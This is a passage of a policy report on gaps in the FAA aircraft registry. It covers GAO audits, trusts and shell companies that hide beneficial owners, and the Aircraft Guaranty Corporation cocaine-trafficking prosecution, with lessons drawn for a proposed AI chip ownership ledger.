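GAO began its 2020 data matching by comparing addresses in the registry's 2018 file with the Postal Service's address data from June 2019. Where it could, it first replaced mail drops with physical addresses from an internal FAA list. About 25,000 registrants' addresses, or 9 percent, matched no valid postal address. Over 2,000 entries, about 1 percent, gave a mail drop with no physical address, which breaks the FAA's rules. Among dealers, just over 300 addresses, or about 3 percent, matched no valid postal address.

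GAO then investigated seven of the aircraft cases and found that three owners had broken the rules. One had given the address of a UPS Store, which investigators visited, and two had given only the addresses of *registered agents*, the firms that companies authorize to receive legal papers for them. In two other cases, the owner had supplied a physical address, but the FAA hadn't entered it in the right file. In another, the owner had reported a move, but the FAA hadn't yet updated the data. Seven cases are too few to estimate what share of the 25,000 mismatches were owners' fault, but they show that some errors arose at the FAA's office in Oklahoma City, where staff typed in addresses by hand and could override prompts from their address-checking software.

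In the seventh case, the FAA revoked one company's registrations for five aircraft in 1971 but didn't take them off the register until 2019. The notices it sent to the company's original address came back as undeliverable. The entries had stayed on the register through the annual reports, the three-yearly reports and the re-registration that was supposed to clear out old records by the end of 2013. GAO also found a registration that the FAA cancelled four years after it expired. An expiry date only starts the process of removing a record, and an examiner still has to finish it.

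GAO's second exercise looked for signs that a registration might deserve investigation. It chose five risk indicators after talking to FAA and law-enforcement officials:

| Risk indicator | What GAO used | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| A registered agent's address as the owner's physical address | Addresses shared by several companies, followed by research on a sample | At least 4,080 uses |
| A trust for a foreign owner, or a trust holding a company's voting shares | An internal FAA list, April 2018 to May 2019 | About 6,800 registrations |
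| An address in a country linked to drug production or money laundering | State Department country lists | 251 registrations that also used one of these trusts |
| An owner under US sanctions | Treasury Department lists, March 2019 | Six aircraft, one of them found through case research |
| An accident or incident outside the United States | National Transportation Safety Board data, 2010 to 2018 | 303 cases |

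GAO found at least one indicator in more than 17,000 of roughly 300,000 registrations. Over 15,000 had only one, about 2,000 had two, and 140 had three or more.

An honest owner could easily have any of the first three indicators or the last. One registered agent that GAO looked into also acted as a trustee for aircraft owners from the same office, so its address was the correct one to give when it was the registered owner. Companies with many foreign shareholders use trusts because they can't otherwise meet the citizenship rules. A crash in the Caribbean is not by itself evidence of who owned the airplane.

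One agent's address appeared on 965 registrations, about 760 of which belonged to some 280 differently named businesses. Another agent's address appeared on more than 3,220. An investigator who looked up any of these aircraft would find the address of a real building, but the owner almost certainly didn't work there.

The sanctions match is closer to evidence of wrongdoing, but it probably missed some aircraft. The FAA kept the names of many foreign owners and shareholders in scanned documents that software couldn't search, so GAO could match only the names in searchable fields. The Treasury had already told the FAA about four of the six aircraft.

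### Decay and concealment

Most of these findings describe records that went out of date. An owner moved, died, or sold or scrapped the airplane, and either nobody told the FAA or the FAA didn't update the file. Such records leave signs such as returned mail, impossible addresses and unrenewed certificates. Periodic renewal clears many outdated records.

Owners who hide their identities may keep their registration records in better order than other owners do. Someone who registers an airplane through a nominee wants the registration to stay valid, and so has good reason to keep the address working and renew on time. This is especially true for flights abroad, where FAA officials told GAO that "nefarious actors" prefer a US registration. A cleanup that removes neglected records may therefore leave a larger share of deceptive ones among those that remain.

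When tens of thousands of owners have bad addresses for innocent reasons, a letter returned from a trafficker's address doesn't stand out. Renewal can't expose a nominee, but it helps investigators by leaving them fewer innocent explanations to rule out. That is a good reason to clean up a register, though it doesn't show that the cleanup has caught anyone.

None of the audits measured how common concealment is, and GAO's counts provide only loose bounds. The FAA revoked 51 aircraft registrations between 2010 and 2018, 41 of them in the first two years. One company that wasn't valid under state law accounted for more than 40 of the FAA's enforcement actions. The revocations surely undercount deceptive registrations, because FAA officials said that most owners fix a violation once notified, after which the agency takes no further action. The 17,000 flags almost certainly overcount them by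 a wide margin.

GAO followed up by reviewing 20 flagged files, giving priority to those with several indicators or more serious ones. The files generally had the characteristics GAO had searched for, but apart from the sanctions cases it found no further signs of risk. The sample wasn't representative, and GAO said it couldn't estimate how much risk the flags represented as a proportion of all registrations. Of the 6,800 trust registrations, GAO linked two to people under sanctions and four to an FAA revocation or suspension, and 16 appeared to involve shell companies. Together these make up at most 22 registrations, or about 0.3 percent.

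### How much a flag proves

A flag is weak evidence of illicit use even when the indicators are good. Suppose that 300 of 300,000 registered aircraft are in illicit use, and that the 17,000 flags include 240 of them. Then 80% of the aircraft in illicit use would be flagged, but only about 1.4% of the flags would be correct. The 300 and the 240 are invented, since nobody knows the real numbers.

These flags would catch 80 percent of the illicit aircraft, which sounds impressive. But an investigator who opened a flagged file at random would find an illicit aircraft only 240 times in 17,000, or about 1.4 percent of the time. The other 16,760 flags would fall on lawful owners. The general formula is:

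share of flags that are right = (share of aircraft that are illicit × share of those that get flagged) ÷ share of all aircraft that get flagged

In the example, the share of flags that are right is (0.001 × 0.80) ÷ 0.0567, or about 1.4 percent. The share is low mainly because illicit aircraft are rare. If 3,000 aircraft were illicit and the same 17,000 flags still included 80 percent of them, about 14 percent of the flags would be right.

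The flags would still help investigators decide where to look first. In the original example, they would find one illicit aircraft in about every 71 flagged files, compared with one in every 1,000 files picked from the whole register. But if each file took a day to investigate properly, one person would need about 70 years to get through 17,000 files.

Investigators could reasonably start with the 140 registrations that had three or more indicators. Suppose that 14 of the 240 flagged illicit aircraft were among them. One file in ten would then lead to an illicit aircraft, but the other 226 would be in the much larger group with one or two indicators, and another 60 would have no flag at all. A stricter threshold wastes less of investigators' time but misses more illicit aircraft. A trafficker who learned the indicators could also try to avoid them.

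A chip ledger would have the same problem if diverted chips were a small share of the total. But chips change hands in bulk, so officials could flag owners or shipments rather than single chips. They would have fewer files to review, but wrongly clearing one could let through thousands of chips.

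## How trusts and companies keep the real owner out of the record

Non-citizen trusts and voting trusts, two of the structures that GAO flagged, exist because federal law reserves the US aircraft register mainly for Americans. An individual has to be a US citizen or permanent resident, and a partnership qualifies only if every partner is an individual US citizen. A corporation has to pass the tests described earlier, including that US citizens hold at least 75 percent of the votes.

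A US-organized company that fails those tests can register an aircraft only if it bases and mainly uses the aircraft in the United States. The FAA considers this usage requirement met if at least 60 percent of the aircraft's flight hours in every six-month period are in the United States. According to GAO, the condition goes back to changes Congress made in the late 1970s to stop the register from becoming a "flag of convenience".

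Many foreign owners want an N-number anyway. GAO mentions higher resale value, fewer airworthiness checks by foreign authorities, and the chance to avoid foreign taxes and inspection fees. Lenders like the FAA's safety standards. But a foreigner who lives abroad has to find an American to be the owner, even if he is honest and willing to be identified.

A chip ledger could avoid this problem by accepting owners of any nationality, because an honest foreign buyer then wouldn't need a trustee. Export controls would still give some buyers a reason to hide behind one, but that group would be smaller, and officials would have better reason to look at it.

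### How a non-citizen trust works

A non-citizen trust separates legal title to the aircraft, which goes to an American, from the benefit of owning it, which stays with the foreigner. The usual steps are:

1. The foreign owner, called the trustor, signs a trust agreement with a US trustee, often a bank or a specialist trust company. The trustor is usually also the beneficiary.
2. The trustor signs a bill of sale transferring title to the trustee.
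3. The trustee applies to register the aircraft as its owner and sends the FAA the trust documents, along with an affidavit about foreign control.
4. The trustee hands the aircraft back under a lease or operating agreement, so that the trustor can use it or let someone else use it.
5. The FAA enters the trustee's name and address in the registry.

The main safeguard is a limit on foreign control. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents may together hold no more than 25 percent of the power to direct or remove the trustee, though they may hold all of the beneficial interest. The trustee must also swear that it knows of no relationship that would give them more than 25 percent of the power to influence its decisions. This promise is weak because a trustee that asks few questions can make it truthfully.

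The trustee is also less independent than the 25 percent figure suggests, because a foreign owner who can't freely replace the trustee can still take the aircraft back. Under the model trust agreement in the FAA's *Notice of Policy Clarification for the Registration of Aircraft* (2013), the trustee holds title only until the trustor directs it in writing to distribute the aircraft. The FAA also lets a foreign trustor end the trust, although it expects that this would normally end the registration too.

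The operating agreement often gives the foreign owner still more control. When the FAA reviewed some of these agreements, it found many with clauses that changed or contradicted the trust agreement. Since 2013 it has required applicants to submit them. The industry worried about confidentiality and about old agreements clouding the title when the aircraft was sold, so the FAA agreed to return an agreement after review if the applicant asks, keeping only a brief summary. An investigator who opens the file years later may therefore not find the document most likely to show who had the use of the aircraft.

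### Voting trusts, companies and other people's addresses

A voting trust is used when the owner is a US corporation but foreigners hold too many of its votes. The shareholders transfer their voting rights to US trustees and keep their economic stake, which brings the US share of the votes up to the required 75 percent. The registry then lists the corporation as the owner. If the trust ends and the US share falls below 75 percent, the corporation loses its citizenship for registration purposes.

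Each voting trustee must swear that they are independent. The trustee can't be a past, present or prospective director, employee, lawyer or agent of anyone else in the agreement, or do business with them as a creditor or supplier. GAO warned that a trustee may not be independent in practice, for instance when they work for the intermediary that set up the corporation. The FAA receives a copy of the agreement, but it kept the shareholders' names, among others, in scans that can't be searched.

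A limited liability company, or LLC, is simpler and far more common. The FAA requires more information from an LLC than from an ordinary corporation, including information about its members (its owners) and an explanation of how it qualifies as a US citizen. But a member can be another company, and FAA officials told GAO that an LLC's structure may change at any time after registration. AIN's *Bizjet Owner Privacy Challenges and Solutions* (2025) advises owners who want privacy to give the LLC a name that doesn't identify them and to have unrelated managers sign for it. It also notes that Delaware and Nevada let people form LLCs without publicly disclosing their owners.

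A company is called a "shell" because it does little or no business, whatever its legal form. An LLC that exists only to hold title to one airplane may count as a shell even if its owner set it up for ordinary tax or liability reasons. FAA officials have also seen "stacked" shells, where one owns another, so an investigator who traces the owner of one company finds a second company.

Many of these companies give a registered agent's address, which can leave the FAA unable to reach them by mail. In one case GAO studied, an aircraft crashed abroad while a foreign government was operating it. The FAA sent several letters to the registered owner, and the agent refused them all.

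People can combine these layers. GAO describes a real registration, with the names changed, in which an intermediary made himself director of a new corporation, "N003 Inc.", and listed its registered agent's address as the owner's. The corporation then became trustee for a foreign company, "DEF Ltd." GAO identified no wrongdoing and never learned who the beneficial owner was. The trustee itself appeared to be a shell company. The rules allow this because they don't require a trustee to be a bank or have its own office.

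### A bank, an island company and a post office box

According to GAO, a bank registered an aircraft in 2010 as trustee of a non-citizen trust it had set up for a wealthy foreign national. Anyone who looked up the N-number would have found the bank's name rather than the beneficial owner's.

A more determined investigator could have asked for the trust agreement, which named the trustor as a company in the British Virgin Islands. Its correspondence address was a post office box in Switzerland, and its email address belonged to another trust company. Two people had signed for the trustor as directors of two further companies, which also looked like intermediaries. The signatures were illegible, and nobody had printed the names underneath.

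The FAA had the trust agreement it required, but the ownership trail from that agreement ran through three countries and at least four firms without reaching a named person. In 2019 the foreign national let the Justice Department take the aircraft and other property in exchange for the release of some frozen assets. The settlement included no finding of guilt or wrongdoing, so the case is much stronger evidence about the paperwork than about the owner.

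The bank may well have known who its client was. Anti-money-laundering law requires US banks to check their customers, and since May 2018 they have had to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company that opens an account, plus one person who controls it. Most other intermediaries have no such duty, though several told GAO they ran their own checks. Either way, the name would be in the intermediary's files, and the FAA would have to ask for it.

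### What happened when auditors asked the trustees

By 2010 the FAA was having trouble getting basic information from trustees about aircraft flying abroad. In May of that year it stopped accepting non-citizen trusts, but soon relented after what NBAA (2014) calls an "immediate outcry" from aviation groups. After two public meetings and several rounds of comments, it settled on the policy of June 2013. *FAA Finishes Its Evaluation of Non-U.S. Citizen Trusts for Aircraft Ownership* (2013), written by lawyers for their clients, says trusts survived with "modest and predictable conditions".

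The policy treats a trustee as the owner "for all purposes" under the regulations, with the same duties as any other owner. The FAA expects a trustee to be able to report within two business days who normally operates the aircraft, where that person lives or does business, where the aircraft is based, and where its records are. It allows five business days for details such as the crew, flights on particular dates, and maintenance.

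The FAA called the deadlines guidelines and said that missing one would not automatically bring sanctions. Both lists are also about the operation of the aircraft, and neither includes the natural person behind the trustor. A trustee could therefore answer every question promptly without naming the beneficial owner.

The inspector general's office had objected at once that a registry should already contain the information its users need. It then tested whether the trustees had it. *Management Advisory on Registration of Aircraft to U.S. Citizen Trustees* (King, 2014) reports the results for the five trustees with the most registrations. Auditors randomly sampled 77 of their 5,379 aircraft and found that the trustees held 47 of them for foreigners. When asked for the identities and locations of those 47 owners, the trustees couldn't provide them for 35, or 74 percent. One trustee demanded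 a subpoena first, and those that did answer took nearly two months.

In another case, an FAA inspector investigated a complaint that a Boeing 737 was flying in violation of US rules, possibly to earn illegal revenue. The inspector reached the foreign trustor, who had leased the airplane to a rental service that based it in the United Arab Emirates and couldn't say who was flying it.

This is the best evidence on how well a policy of asking later can work, but it has limits. King wrote that trustees "could not or would not" supply the information, without distinguishing between the two. An auditor may also have less leverage than the agency that can revoke the registration. The FAA was applying its new guidance only to new or amended registrations, according to NBAA, so the sample mostly tested older trusts. Even allowing for all this, 35 out of 47 is a poor result for the country's largest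 trustees, which should have been among the best organized.

The audit also found that all 47 trusts let the foreign trustor remove the trustee, which the inspector general read as a breach of the 25 percent limit. This was probably standard drafting rather than evasion. An FAA lawyer had written in 2002 that removal rights must be limited to cases involving "cause", and many in the industry seem to have taken this as permission to grant such rights. The Aviation Working Group, which represents manufacturers, lessors and lenders among others, told the FAA that strict compliance wasn't practical and asked it not to enforce the rule strictly. The FAA refused, pointing out that the wording had been plain since 1979 and that trusts from the following years had complied. But it had kept registering aircraft whose trust agreements clearly broke the rule.

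The FAA did not accept the inspector general's broader criticism. Its deputy chief counsel, Marc Warren, told an industry conference in early 2014 that the two offices had "a fundamental difference" of opinion about these trusts.

The sample suggests that a chip ledger should collect the beneficial owner's name when someone registers a chip. A custodian that has promised to find out the name later may have no current contact with the client, and by then the chips could be in another country.

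### How many aircraft have hidden owners

Nobody knows how many aircraft have hidden owners, and the published figures measure different things. The largest comes from "Secrets in the Sky", a two-part Boston Globe investigation by Jaimi Dowdell and Kelly Carr from September 2017. According to CBS News' *Boston Globe Spotlight Team Uncovers Poor FAA Oversight, Licensees' Links To Terror*, the investigation found that one in six US aircraft was registered in a way that made the owner hard to identify. A later Globe article, which a pilot copied into the forum thread *Trouble ahead for N-reg's on a Trust*, put the number at more than 50,000.

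| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, 2013 | Trust registrations with incomplete records | About 5,600 | 37 of a random sample of 68 |
| Boston Globe, 2017 | Aircraft registered in ways that can hide the owner | More than 50,000 | The reporters' investigation |
| GAO, 2018 data | Aircraft registered to LLCs | 54,549 | Registration type in the FAA's data |
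| GAO, 2018 data | Companies using voting trusts | About 4,200 | Estimate |
| GAO, 2018 data | Non-citizen trusts | About 3,300 | Estimate |
| GAO, 2018 data | Likely shell companies | About 2,300 | Estimate |

GAO's four categories overlap, since a shell company may also be an LLC. If they didn't, they would total about 64,300 aircraft, or 22 percent of the register. If the three smaller groups fell entirely within the LLCs, the total would be 54,549, or just under 19 percent. The Globe's figure of one in six is a little below that range, but the reporters may not have counted the same aircraft.

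Almost all of GAO's total comes from LLCs. The other three groups come to at most 9,800 aircraft, or about 3 percent. An LLC can hide an owner, but someone who puts a plane into one on a lawyer's advice may not be hiding anything, and may be named in the FAA's file. The Globe's figure also covers methods that *can* conceal an owner, so neither figure is a count of owners whom the FAA couldn't find.

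Gilbert (2017), in *Boston Globe Slams FAA Oversight of Private Aircraft*, repeats the Globe's findings that Delaware firms owned 11,000 aircraft and that 2,000 companies with 3,500 aircraft shared one address in Wilmington. GAO later found one agent's address on more than 3,220 registrations. This may be the same address, but GAO didn't name it. Gilbert also criticized the reporters for not contacting any of the general aviation associations. That is a fair complaint about the balance of the series, but it doesn't affect the counts.

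The inspector general's 54 percent probably covers trusts for Americans as well as trusts for foreign owners. The 2013 audit describes the 10,292 aircraft it sampled from as belonging to trusts for foreign owners, but King's advisory calls the same group "aircraft trust registrations", which would include both. His sample implies that about 2,100 of the aircraft held by the five largest trustees were not held for foreigners. If there were about as many trusts then as in 2019, when the FAA counted 11,364, no more than about 9,300 could have been for foreign owners, which is fewer than the audit's 10,292.

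The 5,600 figure is therefore best read as an estimate of incomplete records among trusts in general. The sampling error is large, with a range of roughly 4,600 to 6,600 at 90 percent confidence. An incomplete record also doesn't always mean that a trustee broke a rule, because the FAA didn't require trustees to identify trustors, beneficiaries or operators as a condition of registration. The estimate partly reflects missing information that the auditors thought the FAA needed but that the FAA hadn't asked for.

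Two other estimates are similar but hard to reconcile. King estimated that the five largest trustees alone held 3,283 aircraft for foreigners. GAO estimated 3,300 non-citizen trusts for the whole register about five years later, a total that should have been higher because it also covered thousands of smaller trustees. Either such trusts had become rarer or the two offices identified them differently. GAO also found 6,794 registrations on an FAA list that combines non-citizen trusts with voting trusts, whereas its separate estimates for the two add up to 7,500. The difference is hard to resolve because the FAA began tracking both kinds only in April 2018, after allowing non-citizen trusts for almost forty years, and put them in one category.

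### The case for trusts

The industry defends non-citizen trusts by pointing to ordinary users such as airlines and leasing companies, which have used them for decades. NBAA (2017) made this point after leaked documents from the law firm Appleby drew press attention to the trusts. In a financing deal, a trust lets a foreign-owned aircraft stay under FAA inspection and maintenance rules. The FAA cited the growth of foreign investment in aircraft when it updated its trust rules in 1979.

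A large public company's shares trade every day, so it could count as a US citizen one week and as foreign the next, depending on who had bought its stock. It can't sensibly register and deregister its jets each time its status changes. AVweb's *Registration Trusts Make The News* argues that for many such companies a trust is the only way to get an N-number, and GAO accepted that a trust or a voting trust may be the best option for some US-based corporations.

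These are good reasons for allowing trusts, but they don't require the beneficial owner to be secret. An airline that leases a jet through a trust generally has its name painted on the side. US securities law already makes investors disclose holdings above 5 percent of a public company. Such owners would lose little by giving their names to the FAA.

Privacy is the argument that does support secrecy. AIN's *FAA Mulls Options for More-transparent Aircraft Registry* (2018) reports that an FAA lawyer told an industry conference after the Globe series that the agency "wants to provide as much transparency as possible" while considering owners' privacy concerns. But the government can know who owns an aircraft without telling the public. By mid-2025, about 200 owners had used that year's opt-out from the FAA's public websites, according to Flying411, citing Aviation Week. The remaining fear is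 that the FAA would leak the names, which is a reason to fix its computer security before collecting them.

The FAA agrees that the trustee carries an owner's full legal responsibility, so the industry can also say that somebody is always answerable. But during the consultation, some commenters argued that a trustee could meet its duties by signing a contract that required the operator to obey the rules. The FAA rejected this. And even a fully liable trustee may be unable to say who controls the trustor if it never asked.

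A Drug Enforcement Administration official told GAO of two investigations in which he could never identify the beneficial owner, and other agents said that working through layers of trusts and companies slowed their cases. Some pilots, though, think the police have little reason to complain. One contributor to the forum thread argued that police can "just ask" a bank, since any offshore company that pays for an airplane needs an account somewhere. Another said that the trusts common among European owners of light aircraft aren't anonymous. Both points are plausible for cooperative countries and small airplanes.

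The strongest argument for allowing these trusts is that few have any known link to crime. GAO's matching found at most 22 doubtful registrations among about 6,800, which makes a ban hard to justify. The low count is weaker evidence that the remaining trusts have no link to crime, because a trust that successfully hides a criminal wouldn't appear among the 22.

The remaining check is the vetting that trustees do themselves. Trust companies told WFAA, a Texas television station, that they use "due diligence" to check that owners are reputable. Sometimes this works well. King describes a large US bank that became trustee for a Lebanese politician's aircraft in 2006. When banking rules required the bank to find out more about its client, it learned that the politician had the backing of a designated terrorist organization. The bank resigned as trustee, and the registration ended.

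But owners choose their trustees. *Criminal Exploitation of the Federal Aviation Administration Registry* (Grassley, 2024), a US senator's report for the Caucus on International Narcotics Control, quotes a drug pilot's testimony from the trial of the owner of Aircraft Guaranty Corporation, a Texas trust company. The pilot said that people in Mexico who planned to use an airplane illegally looked for trust companies that didn't require many documents or much vetting. One witness can't show how common this was, but the incentive is plausible, since a bad client turned away by a careful bank can try somewhere else. If a chip ledger let resellers or custodians vouch for their customers, diverted chips would tend to collect with whichever ones asked the fewest questions, so checking the average one would reveal very little.

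## What case files show about traffickers and fraudsters

The trial at which the drug pilot testified produced the fullest public account of how traffickers have used the registry. In 2023, a federal jury in Texas convicted the defendant, Aircraft Guaranty Corporation (AGC) owner Debra Mercer-Erwin, of conspiring to distribute cocaine but acquitted her of conspiring to break aircraft registration laws.

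### More than a thousand aircraft in Onalaska

Onalaska, Texas, is a lakeside town of about 3,000 people with no airport. In early 2019, FAA records listed more than 1,000 aircraft there, more than in Seattle, San Diego or New York City. WFAA began looking into the town after a tip, according to KENS 5, another Texas television station. WFAA's *Broken Trust* describes how its reporters traced the aircraft to two post office boxes and then to AGC, which had once been based in the town.

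AGC held title to aircraft as a trustee for foreign owners so that the aircraft could carry N-numbers. Mercer-Erwin bought AGC in 2014 and ran it from Oklahoma City, where she also owned Wright Brothers Aircraft Title. According to the IRS's *Oklahoma City woman sentenced for federal drug trafficking, money laundering* (2024), Wright Brothers filed AGC's papers with the FAA and often held the buyer's money during a sale. Many of AGC's deals therefore had no outside title or escrow agent who could question an odd transaction.

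Mercer-Erwin told WFAA in 2019 that AGC collected its clients' passports and addresses and stayed in contact with them. She asked why a criminal would want to hand over so much personal information.

By then, AGC's aircraft had been in trouble for years, in some cases since before she bought the company. One, flown by a twice-convicted drug smuggler, crashed into a house in Caracas in 2008, killing seven people. In 2013 an AGC helicopter crashed on a golf course in Mexico, killing five. A lawyer for three of the families never learned who owned it. He won a $15 million judgment against the Mexican company that operated the helicopter, but WFAA reported that the families couldn't make AGC pay because it wasn't the real owner, which seems to contradict the industry's argument that a trustee is always answerable.

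From late 2018, foreign authorities began finding AGC aircraft with much larger loads. The indictment, trial testimony and WFAA's reporting describe these cases:

| Date | What happened | Cocaine on board | AGC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Crashed in Venezuela | 1,200 kg | Not reported |
| March 2019 | Crashed in Mexico, killing a pilot | 1,215 kg | Said the wreck displayed the N-number of a different AGC aircraft |
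| January 2020 | Seized in Guatemala | About 1,700 kg | Mercer-Erwin told an associate that it was "no longer registered" |
| February 2020 | Seized in Belize | 2,310 kg | Returned title to the foreign owner |
| July 2020 | Shot down by the Venezuelan military | Not reported | Returned title to the foreign owner in June 2021 |

In March 2019, AGC's agent in Mexico, Guillermo Garcia, offered to help Mercer-Erwin spot fake passports. He wrote that this would "drastically reduce" the use of the trusts for drug activities. She turned him down, according to testimony reported by WFAA. Her lawyers argued that she couldn't possibly keep up with more than 1,000 aircraft. That is a reasonable explanation for not knowing where each airplane was on a given day, but it doesn't explain why she refused help checking identities.

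Accounts differ on how the investigation began. The prosecutor, Ernest Gonzalez, said his supervisors asked him to look into AGC because of WFAA's reporting. Homeland Security investigators in Brownsville, Texas, then brought him the same case, which they had built from drug seizures. The IRS says the investigation began with irregular filings and the discovery of drugs on AGC aircraft. The registry helped either way, because reporters could search its addresses and an N-number on a wreck led to the trustee. In none of these accounts does an FAA examiner notice the pattern.

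Investigators also checked the rest of AGC's fleet. According to Grassley's 2024 report, a Homeland Security agent testified that they found criminal or other derogatory information on over 100 aircraft, which required follow-up interviews in person. That is up to a tenth of the fleet. These leads don't prove that the aircraft carried drugs, but there were far more of them than the 22 doubtful registrations that GAO's data matching found among about 6,800 trusts. GAO's figure may be low partly because it relied mainly on sanctions lists and FAA records, whereas the agents were presumably searching police intelligence.

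### Three sales in one day

The jet seized in Belize was a Gulfstream with the N-number N311BD. On December 16, 2019, an air museum sold it to a company connected to the Sinaloa Cartel, a Mexican drug-trafficking organization. That company sold it for $1 to Heriberto Calderon Gastelum, a convicted drug smuggler whom the United States had deported in 2010. He transferred it to AGC, and Mercer-Erwin's daughter, Kayleigh Moffett, filed the bill of sale. The jet left for Mexico six days later, and Belize seized it 67 days after that in the largest cocaine seizure in the country's history.

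The chain of bills of sale that AGC needed to register the jet included Calderon Gastelum under his own name. Gonzalez said that a simple Google search would have revealed his criminal record, but FAA examiners didn't check who the people named in the documents were. His smuggling conviction and his ownership of the jet for less than a day were better reasons to ask questions than the $1 price, which may be less suspicious than it looks because aircraft bills of sale often state a nominal amount.

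Moffett also declared to the FAA on December 16 that the jet, N311BD, would fly from California to Mexico, so the FAA had the smuggler's name and planned destination almost a week before takeoff. According to GAO, such a declaration cut the registry's processing time from 16–20 working days to a day or less. Five of the six registrations that GAO linked to sanctions had received this faster service. The FAA didn't pass the declarations to Homeland Security or the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Homeland Security officials told GAO that, in another case, they might have seized an aircraft two years earlier if they had seen its declaration.

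### Paperwork after a seizure

Four days after Belize seized the jet, Mercer-Erwin told Calderon Gastelum that she was deregistering it, according to the indictment. According to trial testimony, AGC filed the document returning title to him in mid-April. The jet was in government custody in Belize at the time, but someone reading only the title record would have seen an ordinary transfer.

AGC remained the owner on paper of the airplane shot down in July 2020 for almost a year afterward. It had registered the airplane a month before the shootdown, and Moffett had filed a declaration that it would fly between two Mexican cities. The FAA didn't ask AGC about the incident until April 2021. AGC had two to five days to respond, but it took nine days and didn't provide the requested information. In June it transferred title to the foreign owner and asked the FAA to cancel the registration.

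*Flying High*, a 2021 investigation by the open-source research group Bellingcat, found a similar sequence for a Challenger jet registered as N100QR. Three entities, two of them with Aircraft Guaranty in their names, filed nine documents about the jet with the FAA on September 17, 2020. The next day, the FAA issued AGC a one-month temporary certificate. Venezuelan forces disabled the jet six days later, and another bill of sale reached the FAA in November. Bellingcat could see who had filed each document and when, but not who owned the jet. Bellingcat acknowledged that the November filing might have recorded an earlier sale that took time to process.

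A Commerce Department agent, Paul Mack, testified that Mercer-Erwin admitted "deregistering" as many as ten planes linked to drug smuggling. Her lawyer suggested that agents could misstate what she had said because they hadn't recorded the interviews. Prosecutors treated the transfers as her attempts to distance herself from the drugs. A trustee who drops a bad client has to return title to somebody, as the bank in the Lebanese politician's case presumably did when it resigned. But Mercer-Erwin's conduct is harder to excuse because she transferred aircraft that foreign governments had already seized and, according to prosecutors, didn't tell the US government about the one in Guatemala.

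The FAA can block such transfers when it knows about the problem. After Mercer-Erwin's arrest in December 2020, it suspended title transfers for more than four dozen trust aircraft at the Justice Department's direction (Wynbrandt 2023, *Former Bizjet Escrow Exec Guilty of Drug Trafficking*). A chip ledger would probably need a similar power to freeze entries. Otherwise the listed owner of a seized chip could report selling it, and the custody record would become inaccurate.

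### What the jury decided

The indictment charged eight people. Corporate Jet Investor's *Wright Brothers Aircraft Title's Debra Mercer-Erwin convicted* reports the jury's verdict on each charge and two co-defendants' guilty pleas. The broker Federico Machado, who ran the fake aircraft sales with Mercer-Erwin, later pleaded guilty.

| Charge | Mercer-Erwin (jury) | Moffett (plea) | Villaurrutia (plea) | Machado (plea) |
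|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to make and distribute cocaine | Guilty | – | – | – |
| Conspiracy to make and distribute cocaine for import to the US | Guilty | – | Guilty | – |
| Money laundering conspiracy | Guilty | – | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud or wire fraud conspiracy | Guilty | Guilty | – | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to commit export violations | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | – |
| Conspiracy to commit registration violations | Not guilty | – | – | – |

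None of these four people has a conviction for the registration charge. The charge takes its name, "registration violations involving aircraft not providing air transportation", from the title of 49 U.S.C. 46306, which punishes false filings with the registry. The IRS announcement still calls AGC's aircraft "illegally registered". Prosecutors said that Mercer-Erwin had given false locations and forged documents, but the jury acquitted her of conspiring to break the registration laws. The entry naming AGC as trustee was legally true, because AGC did hold title. This may help explain the acquittal, although juries don't give reasons.

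The acquittal weakens the case for relying on penalties instead of checking applications. Prosecutors could punish Mercer-Erwin for what she knew about the drugs, but doing so required years of investigation and evidence from several countries. Her lawyer told the jury that no specific rule required a trustee to run background checks on foreign clients. David Hernandez, an aviation lawyer, called the verdict "a vindication for the trust structure" in one sense, but said that prosecutors still seemed to expect trustees to know how their aircraft were operated.

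The export charge concerned the filings the government requires when an aircraft leaves the country for good. Mack works for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls on AI chips. He testified that AGC had to make these filings as the registered owner, and that trustees such as Wells Fargo and the Bank of Utah did so. The defendant's lawyers said filing wasn't her responsibility. Other trust companies had reason to welcome her acquittal, since some had admitted they hadn't always filed correctly. A chip ledger that allowed one party to hold title while another used the chips would have to specify which of them must report an export.

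The wire fraud conviction concerned a different scheme. Machado persuaded investors to put deposits for aircraft purchases into Wright Brothers' escrow accounts, and the money went to earlier investors and to companies he controlled. Mercer-Erwin told agents that none of the 50 to 100 aircraft was ever sold. Investors lost at least $240 million. A forensic accountant traced $75 million to Machado and $4.9 million in fees to Mercer-Erwin, who denied involvement and blamed Machado. A title search and a call to the real owner could have exposed some of the fake sales, but several of the aircraft were in Japan, India or China and may not have been on the US register. Gonzalez said the investors didn't check because they were too confident of a lucrative return.

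In November 2024 Judge Amos Mazzant sentenced Mercer-Erwin to 16 years in prison, followed by five years of supervised release, according to AIN's *Former Bizjet Escrow Exec Sentenced in Drug Scheme*. The sentence covers both the fake sales and the drug conspiracies, so it doesn't show how seriously the court took misuse of the registry. Mercer-Erwin said after the verdict that she intended to appeal, The Dallas Express reported, but it is unclear whether an appeals court has ruled. Moffett received five years' probation.

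The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported that Argentina extradited Machado in November 2025 and that prosecutors would drop the drug charge as part of his plea deal. He pleaded guilty to the money laundering and wire fraud conspiracies on May 18, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Findings of Fact and Recommendation on Guilty Plea* (2026). Mazzant later accepted the plea but had not set a sentence when La Voz de San Justo published *Fred Machado condenado en EE.UU. por lavado de dinero y fraude electrónico*.

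### Whether the indictment reduced drug flights

Jesus Daniel Romero, who led a US anti-drug task force in Guatemala, testified that drug flights peaked at over 120 aircraft before the indictment. He said they clearly fell within 90 to 120 days of its publication, especially flights by jets and by aircraft with N-numbers. Alex Humberto Landino, a Colombian air force officer, told the jury that the number of jets carrying drugs in the Caribbean fell 59 percent from 2020 to 2022. Grassley cites a 64.84 percent fall in drug flights, which a Colombian officer attributed to both the indictment and better international coordination.

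These before-and-after figures come from prosecution witnesses, and they don't isolate the indictment's effect from other changes in those years. AGC was also far from the only source of aircraft. Bellingcat identified 12 US-registered aircraft that Venezuelan forces had destroyed since 2019, and only two appeared to belong to AGC. If the indictment did cause much of the decline, it probably also frightened other trustees and brokers, which is plausible because investigators extended their review to dozens of other trust companies.

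### Villaurrutia and Nuñez

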